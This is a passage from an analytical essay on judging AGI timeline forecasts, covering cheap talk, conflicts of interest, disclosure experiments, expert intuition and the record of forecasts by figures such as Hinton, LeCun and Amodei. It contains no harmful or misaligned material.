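In the earlier example, a reader had a credence of 40% in AGI by the end of 2029. A company leader would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI would arrive by then and 0.6 if it wouldn't, so hearing the statement raised the reader's credence to 50%. Suppose the reader instead hears "soon" from someone with nothing to gain, who would say it with probability 0.9 if AGI would arrive by then but only 0.2 if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the odds rise from 0.67 to 3 and the reader's credence rises to 75%. The results differ only because the company leader is more likely to say "soon" when AGI won't arrive by then.

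If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will arrive soon, hearing "soon" from a promoter who would say it whatever the evidence should leave that estimate at 40%. Readers who dismiss a promoter's claim often go further and treat it as evidence for the opposite, which makes sense only if the promoter is more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

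These ratios take the speaker's habits as fixed, but a speaker who expects the audience to discount his words may exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this with a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on what the sender says about it, where the two want somewhat different actions. Economists call the sender's message *cheap talk* when the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that, once each side has adapted to the other, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

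Suppose the public thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2027 and 2047, while a company leader knows the date and wants the public to expect AGI two years earlier. If people took his dates at face value, he would subtract two years. If they learned to add two years back, he would subtract four, so no exact date he gives is credible. He can credibly convey only whether AGI will come before or after 2041. People who hear "before" expect 2034, the middle of that range, and people who hear "after" expect 2044. If he knows the date is 2041, he wants them to expect 2039, which is equally far from 2034 and 2044, so he has no reason to prefer either message. For any earlier date he does best to say "before", and for any later date "after", so both messages are honest.

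The word "before" covers 14 years and moves the public's expected date by only three, from 2037 to 2034. If the leader wanted people to be wrong by five years or more, he could not convey any information. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, at the extremes, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, and one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing.

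Real speakers face some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most situations between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and models in which people can withhold facts but cannot fake them. Brockman's remark to journalists that OpenAI had reached AGI was close to cheap talk, and OpenAI left the claim out of its launch materials. Test scores and statements in a share prospectus deserve more weight than a date mentioned in an interview, because outsiders can check the scores and false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

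### When the reader can subtract the bias

If a company leader's predicted dates are always four years too early, a reader who knows this can add four years without losing any information, just as one can correct for a clock that is always ten minutes fast. This works as long as the leader doesn't exaggerate more once people correct for it.

The harm comes from not knowing the size of the bias. Suppose bias makes the leader's dates four years too early on average, with a standard deviation of three years, and his honest errors have a standard deviation of four years. After the reader adds four years to correct for the bias, the remaining error has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 years, compared with four for an unbiased forecaster with equally good information. The most accurate weighted average of the two forecasts still gives the leader's 39% of the weight.

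Asking more leaders doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same unknown bias. Their errors then have a correlation of 9/25 = 0.36 even if they never talk to each other, and ten of them are worth only about 2.4 independent forecasters.

### Exaggeration, self-deception and selection

The right correction depends on how the interest affects the forecast.

A leader may exaggerate deliberately, telling investors 2028 while privately expecting 2033. His public statements are then worthless, but his knowledge may still be excellent, so the reader needs to find out what he really believes, for example from long-term contracts, his own investments or what he says under oath.

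An industry leader who forecasts AGI by 2028 may also have talked himself into that date. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it is the usual problem in medicine. Few doctors knowingly recommend a worse treatment because it pays better. They ask what is best for the patient, and when the answer is unclear, they tend to settle on the option that also benefits them. The answer is less clear for AGI timelines than for most medical questions. Evidence of sincerity doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because a leader who would bet his house on 2028 could still have reached the date that way. The reader has to either adjust the forecast for an estimate of the typical bias or rely on evidence that leaves less room for interpretation.

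An industry forecaster may have expected AGI early before he joined his company, and joined for that reason. In that case the job did not change his opinion, which is as informative as it was before. Adjusting it for bias would make it less accurate. But the number of colleagues who agree with him deserves less weight, because people who join for this reason already share the view.

There are signs of selection on both sides. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, before Anthropic had anything to sell. LeCun published his case for world models in 2022, while he still worked for Meta. But an opinion can become harder to give up once money depends on it, so selection does not rule out later motivated reasoning.

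### Insiders who know more and gain more

Company leaders have better information than outsiders but also a stronger motive to exaggerate, and it isn't obvious which matters more. Stock analysts at investment banks are in a similar position, because a bank that takes a company public learns a great deal about it but also hopes to win more of its business.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether inside knowledge or conflict of interest had the stronger effect, using 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. If inside knowledge mattered more, the stocks that an underwriter's analysts recommended should have done better than those that other analysts recommended. They did much worse, with a gap in returns of more than 50% over the two years after the companies went public. Some of this gap had opened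 before the recommendations, since prices had on average been falling in the 30 days before the underwriter's analysts said "buy" and rising before other analysts did. In the first month in which underwriters could comment, analysts at the lead underwriter also issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere.

At 12 of 14 brokerage firms, recommendations of non-clients did better than recommendations of clients, so the banks' analysts were not simply worse at their jobs. Investors partly allowed for the conflict of interest. Share prices rose 2.7% after a recommendation from the company's own bank and 4.4% after one from an outsider. Michaely and Womack conclude that investors did not discount the biased recommendations enough.

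In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for the second figure as low quality.

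If sponsored studies are 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to be favourable, their favourable results can be much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent result then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Overall, 50% of independent studies are favourable, so 63.5% of sponsored ones would be. If all the extra favourable results are for drugs that don't work, sponsored studies are favourable for 47% of those drugs. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.80 / 0.47 = 1.7, and a favourable result raises the probability to only 63%. The loss is smaller if companies test more promising drugs, because some of the extra favourable results are then correct.

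Standard checks of study methods did not explain the difference between sponsored studies and others. Sponsored studies did about as well on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to match their results. Readers of company research on AI should therefore look at the measurements before the summary, and should not assume that careful methods rule out bias.

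*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry together with others. Both percentages are high partly because successful trials attract more citations, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone.

None of this measures the bias in AI timelines. Drug companies work under rules about trial design and reporting that have no equivalent for forecasts, so the bias in timelines could be larger. We can judge its size better from how far company leaders' past predictions have missed their dates than from any analogy with medicine.

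### Why knowing about a conflict is not enough

Readers know that the head of an AI company profits from enthusiasm about AI, so they might expect to allow for it automatically. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do. They paid 147 students to act as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. They earned more for more accurate estimates.

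Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| Adviser's pay | Advice | Estimate | Estimator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
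| For high estimates, hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by about $2.50 more, but this increase was not statistically significant and did not make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to undervalue jars of coins. Their individual estimates were further from the truth.

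Cain gives two reasons why disclosure might make advisers exaggerate more. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it, or they may feel less guilty about exaggerating because they have warned the audience. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

The coin jars were an odd test because estimators had little information of their own. In a second experiment, 261 people valued four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average, and the estimators had detailed descriptions of each house. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden interest in high estimates suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose that interest in handwriting suggested $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but disclosure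 again made the advisers more biased.

A third experiment tested whether warning people about a number's source reduces its influence. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. Someone who reads "AGI by 2028" may therefore give an estimate closer to 2028 even if they distrust the speaker. Writing down one's own estimate before reading the forecast should help.

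Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker reply that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, and feedback later exposed anyone whose advice fell outside it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition works best when clients soon find out whose advice was good. Someone who says "AGI by 2030" can keep his audience for years before anyone can show he was wrong, and even then he can blame bad luck.

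### What each side has at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports a price of $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. That is about 46 times its annualized revenue for the first half of the year, so buyers were mostly paying for future growth. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at that price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the founders together hold about 10% of the company, or roughly $150 billion.

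The value of that stake depends heavily on expectations. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing valuations of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The difference is worth at least $70 billion to the founders. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic appeared two weeks before the flotation. Anthropic could choose whether to give METR access, and a company with worse news would have had less reason to do so.

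OpenAI is still private but needs investors just as much. The Paypers reports that OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may sell shares to the public as early as 2027. According to a Reuters source, OpenAI told investors in October that growth had accelerated since the release of Astra, the model Brockman had introduced a month earlier with talk of an "AGI era". Huang's company sells the chips that both firms depend on.

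LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build world models. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and an opponent could say the same of him. AMI Labs gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end, but it gains nothing obvious if they believe that human-level AI is decades away. LeCun could probably raise money more easily by promising human-level AI from world models within three years. His financial interest is therefore a stronger reason to discount what he says about language models than what he says about dates.

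Marcus has less money at stake, but his reputation depends on his scepticism. He co-wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), wrote *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) and often criticises the industry in his newsletter. If he said that language models were about to reach AGI, he would lose much of what distinguishes him from other commentators. Even when he praised Astra, he took its use of symbols as support for his own views.

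Forecasters who don't sell AI systems also have reputations to protect. The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario with very short timelines, and a forecast of superintelligence next year attracts more attention than one for 2050. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three possibilities for people who issue such warnings: they could be badly wrong, exaggerating to gain relevance or funding, or right. The same forecaster can be both badly wrong and exaggerating. Volunteers on Metaculus probably have the least to gain from any particular date.

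The size of a financial interest is a poor measure of how much it biases a forecast. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could earn at most $5.50 from a high estimate, yet this raised their advice by 22% even before disclosure. An interest worth billions doesn't necessarily distort a forecast a thousand times as much as one worth millions, and a professional reputation may matter as much to Marcus as shares do to a founder.

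### Statements against interest

An interested speaker is most informative when he says something that could hurt his own interests. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and is spending heavily on AI, said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Suppose a leader in his position would admit to slow progress 20% of the time when progress is slow and 5% of the time when it is not. The admission is then four times as likely if progress is slow, and a reader who was 70% confident that agents were on schedule should drop to 37%. A report that all was well would have been only 1.19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.80) if agents were on schedule, and would have moved the reader from 70% to 73%.

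But the remark may have been less against Zuckerberg's interests than it seems. If Meta's agents were behind its competitors', saying that agents in general were slow would make Meta look better. He also made the remark before OpenAI released Astra, so it is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

Some employees have risked or given up money. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a widely read post in September 2026. In it, Constantin reports, he claimed that people inside these companies think AI may wipe out humanity by 2030. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares vested.

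Sacrifices like these make deliberate exaggeration much less likely. Suppose the leader has a 0.6 chance of saying "soon" when it is false, half from deliberate exaggeration and half from honest error. For a leader who has shown that he means it, only the 0.3 from honest error remains. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the reader's probability that "soon" is true rises from 40% to 67% instead of to 50%.

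This calculation probably gives too much credit to the people who gave up shares to leave. Sincerity doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, and people who leave in alarm may be the most extreme members of a large staff. Thousands of their colleagues kept their shares, and many of them had seen the same systems. Giving up shares is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who expects humanity to die out by 2030. It is good evidence that the leaver is worried, but weaker evidence that AGI is near.

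### When the people building AI ask to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman said he agreed. Two months later Anthropic sold shares. Its prospectus, according to The Paypers, warned that AI could advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it.

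These warnings may be sincere. A slowdown would delay products that Anthropic's investors are paying for, and talk of danger encourages regulation. Amodei and his co-founders were also worried about safety before they had a company to promote. If warnings were merely good advertising, Huang would probably issue them too, but he mostly plays down the dangers.

The warnings may also be useful to the companies. A product that its makers describe as almost too powerful to release sounds impressive, and may attract investors who aren't worried about the danger. Strict rules can burden small competitors more than large ones, and an agreed slowdown would help whichever company is ahead when it starts. A company also risks little by calling for a joint slowdown if the others are unlikely to agree. LeCun dismisses the warnings as bad marketing. The prospectus is weak evidence for either reading, because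 companies that sell shares list possible dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A reader who can't decide between these readings can combine them. Suppose a candid leader would call for a slowdown with probability 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is not, while a calculating leader would do so with probability 0.5 in either case. If the reader thinks the two types are equally likely, the probability of hearing the call is 0.55 if AGI is near and 0.30 if it is not. The call is then about 1.8 times as likely if AGI is near, so a reader who started with a 40% credence that AGI is near should move to 55%. The same reader would move to 80% if certain that the leader was candid, and would stay at 40% if certain that he was calculating.

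Even 55% is too high for a reader who already knew that Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, because someone with that expectation and his long-standing worries was likely to ask for a slowdown anyway. If a company slowed down alone and lost customers to rivals, that would be stronger evidence that its leaders believe what they say, though they could still be wrong about the date.

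## Which expertise bears on AI timelines

A forecaster with nothing to gain may still know little about the question. Hinton, LeCun and Hassabis know a great deal about neural networks, but the date of AGI also depends on the supply of chips and on how far AI can speed up research. Some forecasts also depend on what employers do. Hardly anyone has studied all of this. Readers can learn more from experts if they split the question into parts and ask who knows about each one.

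### Four questions behind one date

Most timelines contain answers to four questions, even when the forecaster never states them. Sarma and colleagues similarly divide the main disagreements into capability, takeoff (how fast capability grows) and diffusion (how fast that capability changes the world).

| Question | Who knows most about it | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Can present methods reach the capability? | Machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists | An earlier machine that got there |
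| How fast do computing power and algorithms improve? | Analysts of chips and investment, people who train models | Knowledge of how long investors will keep paying |
| How much does AI speed up its own research? | Company insiders | Neutrality, and freedom to publish |
| How fast will firms and institutions adopt it? | Economists, people who work in the industry concerned | Knowledge of what future AI will be able to do |

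Cognitive scientists such as Marcus can explain what human thinking involves and which parts of it an AI system still lacks. They know less about whether a machine could get the same results in another way, which is a question for the people who build AI systems. Adoption of AI matters for forecasting mass unemployment, but not for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

Trained forecasters aren't in the table because they turn other people's knowledge into probabilities, and that skill doesn't replace the knowledge itself. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's test results even more than the experts did.

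Splitting a question can also distort the answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock once asked experts whether Canada would break up. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question but to an average of 1.58 when Tetlock divided it into detailed scenarios. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can cause the opposite error. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 11%, which is too low if success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely. It is safer to use a few parts, estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole.

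### When experience produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition that they both accepted. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person needs enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care can notice a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many infants. A stock trader may have as many years of practice, but a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

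Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate. Kahneman and Klein give an example of feedback that was prompt but misleading. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

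Kahneman and Klein also summarise a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. A machine-learning researcher could likewise be very good at predicting whether a change to a model's training will help, but poor at predicting the year AGI will arrive.

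An expert's confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each candidate.

People who forecast when technologies will arrive have few regular patterns to learn from and get feedback very slowly. There are no earlier cases of AGI to learn from, and its arrival may depend on discoveries that nobody has made. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 28 results to tell a fairly good forecaster from someone who always says 50%. A daily rain forecaster has that many after four weeks, but someone who makes one ten-year technology forecast a year gets the first result after ten years and the twenty-eighth after 37. The growth of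 computing power is the most regular of the four parts, since analysts get new figures several times a year and can check their last projection.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition apply most to dates that experts give from experience alone, as company leaders and sceptics usually do in interviews. They apply less to timelines that come from an explicit calculation, which others can check.

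### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study shows how experts perform when the environment is irregular. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, as he and Dan Gardner describe in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Experts typically divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election.

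The average expert was only slightly more accurate than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Collins reports that they did no better in their own field than outside it. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that they did about as well as professionals from other fields, but better than undergraduates. Knowledge therefore helped up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock put at roughly the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers.

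How experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they had studied. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, were less accurate than "foxes", who combined several ideas and often qualified their claims. After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. A reader can look for hedgehog habits both in an executive who extends one curve and in a sceptic who has made one objection for twenty years.

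Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. He thinks the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but doesn't discredit their settled knowledge. This argument does little to defend predictions of when AGI will arrive, which is as controversial as any question Tetlock asked, though it does defend what the same forecasters know about how neural networks learn.

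The experts may also have faced the wrong kind of question. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson discusses the claim that hedgehogs do well at conditional forecasts, such as how much a large stimulus would change GDP. If so, a machine-learning researcher's forecast of what a system could do with ten times today's computing power would be more useful than their forecast of the year AGI will arrive.

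Politics is an imperfect comparison for AI. Tetlock's experts predicted too much change, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament predicted too little progress on AI tests. His study is a good reason to distrust specialists' confidence, but it doesn't show whether readers should move their dates earlier or later.

### Judging outside one's field

The chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers who tested such doses found no such effect. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines competence as having enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

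Trespassing is easy to recognise in Pauling's case but harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. When AGI will arrive is also a hybridized question, so almost anyone who names a year is judging something outside their field.

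Ballantyne argues that experts who realise this have a reason to be less confident unless they have a defence, such as knowing that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills transfer. He thinks these defences seldom work. If one field's evidence settled the date of AGI, for example, it would be hard to explain why informed people still disagree. Skills do sometimes transfer. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target moved to a new depth. But an expert whose skills transfer still needs the other field's evidence.

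In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley believe that outsiders can defend themselves more often than most philosophers allow. They also believe that, to be justified in trespassing on another field, an outsider must know whom to defer to and take that field's opinions and debates very seriously. Readers without technical knowledge can check whether a forecaster engages with the other field. A researcher who predicts mass unemployment and discusses what labour economists have found deserves more weight than one who never mentions them.

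An expert can avoid speaking outside their field by learning the other field or by answering a narrower question. Ballantyne also counts conditional claims as part of an expert's own field. An AI researcher who says "if hospitals adopt these systems as fast as they improve, they will need fewer specialists" has made no claim about how hospitals behave.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton left out that condition in 2016. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He also said hospitals should stop training radiologists.

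The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% in ten years, the health economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026), and there is a severe shortage. Hinton was much closer to right about the technology. Knowable Magazine (2026) concludes that AI now matches or exceeds physicians at reading images, and reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-based medical devices cleared by the US regulator are for radiology. But radiologists and AI miss different things. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz notes that if AI found 95% of the nodules in a lung scan and radiologists found 90%, the radiologists would still catch some that the AI had missed.

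In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to a New York Times report excerpted by New Savanna (2025). He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He explained further in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Demand for health care is elastic, he said, so when scans become cheaper to read, hospitals do more of them. He had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans.

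A simple calculation shows how the two mistakes combine. Let s be the share of a radiologist's time that goes into reading scans, a the share of that reading that AI takes over, and D the number of scans relative to today. If the rest of the work grows in step with the number of scans, the number of radiologists needed, relative to today, is

D × (1 − s × a).

Hinton treated reading scans as a radiologist's whole job, so once AI did all the reading, hospitals would need no radiologists however many scans they did. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans says diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time, with the rest going to supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. On that figure, if AI did all the reading, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but as many as today if they did 50% more scans. If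 AI did half the reading, 20% more scans would be enough to keep the number of radiologists the same.

So the mistake about the job did more damage than the mistake about demand, and Hinton's knowledge of neural networks couldn't have corrected either. It isn't clear how much of the extra demand comes from AI, because hospitals may be doing more scans for other reasons, and Hinton gave no figures. He may not follow the medical side closely even now. He said regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Knowable Magazine's figures imply about a thousand for radiology, though some of those do other things, such as drafting reports.

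Nearly a decade ago, Langlotz answered Hinton by saying that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. He runs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, so he knew both radiology and AI, but he also had an interest in his profession's survival. His good forecast and Hinton's mistake are only one forecast each, which is a short track record for judging either of them, and people remember Hinton's because it failed so publicly.

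### LeCun on whom to ask about jobs

In April 2026 LeCun made a similar point about the whole labour market. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs. According to Business Today (2026), LeCun replied that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect work, and told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself on the subject. In a post on 20 April, LeCun (2026) said Hinton understood these effects even less than Amodei did. He recommended economists instead, naming Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

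This is good advice about adoption. Autor told the New York Times that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do", and Hinton made this mistake in his forecast. *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that some people replied to LeCun that economists are often wrong too. That is true, and it's a reason to give economists modest weight on jobs, but it doesn't show that AI researchers deserve more.

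LeCun didn't quite follow his own advice, because he also asserted that AI is just another technological revolution. Whether that is true depends partly on what AI will be able to do. After earlier revolutions, many people whose jobs disappeared could move to work that machines couldn't do. If AI matched people across most cognitive work, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to, and the history that economists study would be a weaker guide. An economist's forecast therefore depends on an assumption about AI's capabilities that someone else has to supply. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported LeCun's view that AI won't eliminate 20% of jobs. By his own standard, that prediction deserves very little weight.

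### What insiders can see

Staff at AI companies can use models before release, and they know how much their colleagues rely on AI. Sarma and colleagues consider the leading laboratories best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research. This advantage shrinks for longer-range forecasts.

Suppose insiders see each advance six months before the public does, and the variance of a forecast's error grows in proportion to the time between the latest evidence and the date being forecast. For a forecast h years ahead, that gap is h years for an insider and h + 0.5 years for an outsider, so the insider's error variance is smaller by a share of 0.5 / (h + 0.5). The last column shows the result if companies publish sooner, halving the head start.

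| Years ahead | Reduction in error variance, six-month head start | Three-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |

Bias can cancel the advantage. If an insider's interests add 10% to the error variance at every range, the insider is more accurate than an unbiased outsider for forecasts of less than five years and less accurate for longer ones. (All these inputs are invented.)

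The main exception is a feedback loop in AI research. If AI is about to speed up its own development dramatically, internal data from 2026 could be very useful for forecasting 2035. A reader who thinks such a loop is likely should give insiders' evidence more weight in longer-range forecasts, but the reader has to judge that likelihood first, and outsiders' arguments are relevant to that judgment too.

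METR's assessment and the OpenAI and Google figures that Naam used reduced the head start that company staff have over outsiders, though Anthropic's redactions mean that its staff still know more than METR's readers. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to be the only one publishing such measurements, because of competitors and possible regulation, and they suggest that the industry coordinate on common ones.

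Published data would also reach people with skills that insiders may lack, such as economists who can judge whether faster work has produced more valuable results. Publication wouldn't end the disagreement, since even colleagues with the same data disagree about timelines.

### Weighting a person on one part

It is sensible to give people weight on the part of the question they know about, instead of one weight for everything they say. Suppose a reader wants to estimate the chance that AI will be doing most office work by 2035. A machine-learning researcher gives a 60% chance that AI will be capable of it by 2032, and an 80% chance that firms will then adopt it by 2035. An economist says 40% and 20%. Their overall forecasts are 48% and 8%, which average 28%.

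If the reader instead gives the researcher three-quarters of the weight on capability and the economist three-quarters on adoption, the result is

(0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) × (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.19.

The answer falls from 28% to 19%, although each expert still has half the weight overall. The exact weights are a matter of judgement, and a reader who isn't sure which expert knows more about a part should keep the weights for that part close to equal.

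A Turing Award can count heavily when judging a researcher's views on what a type of neural network can learn, but it should count lightly on when AGI will arrive. LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end therefore deserves more weight than his claim that human-level AI is years away. The second claim also depends on how fast researchers find and develop an alternative, and he has no more practice than anyone else at predicting that. Even on neural networks, the award can't settle a dispute between LeCun and Hinton, since they share it.

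## How sceptics, company leaders and survey panels have done so far

By late November 2026, many forecasts about AI had reached their deadlines, and AI had already surpassed others that were not yet due. These forecasts allow a first comparison of how well sceptics, company leaders and survey panels have predicted AI progress, but the result depends a good deal on the scoring method.

### Rules for a fair tally

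Anyone scoring a forecast should start from the forecaster's own words, because forecasts change as other people repeat them. According to Business Today, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that he said half of all white-collar jobs were at risk. Far more people have white-collar jobs than tech jobs, so one version of the warning could come true while the other fails.

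A forecast also needs a date and preferably a probability, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't happen. The scorer has to choose the test before looking at the result. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided she was wrong, but when she scored her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

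A track record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes a test for each claim it logs, and two AI models check the verdicts blind. By mid-August it had settled five of its 12 claims, and only one was correct, a bet by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so one success in five is not a typical rate.

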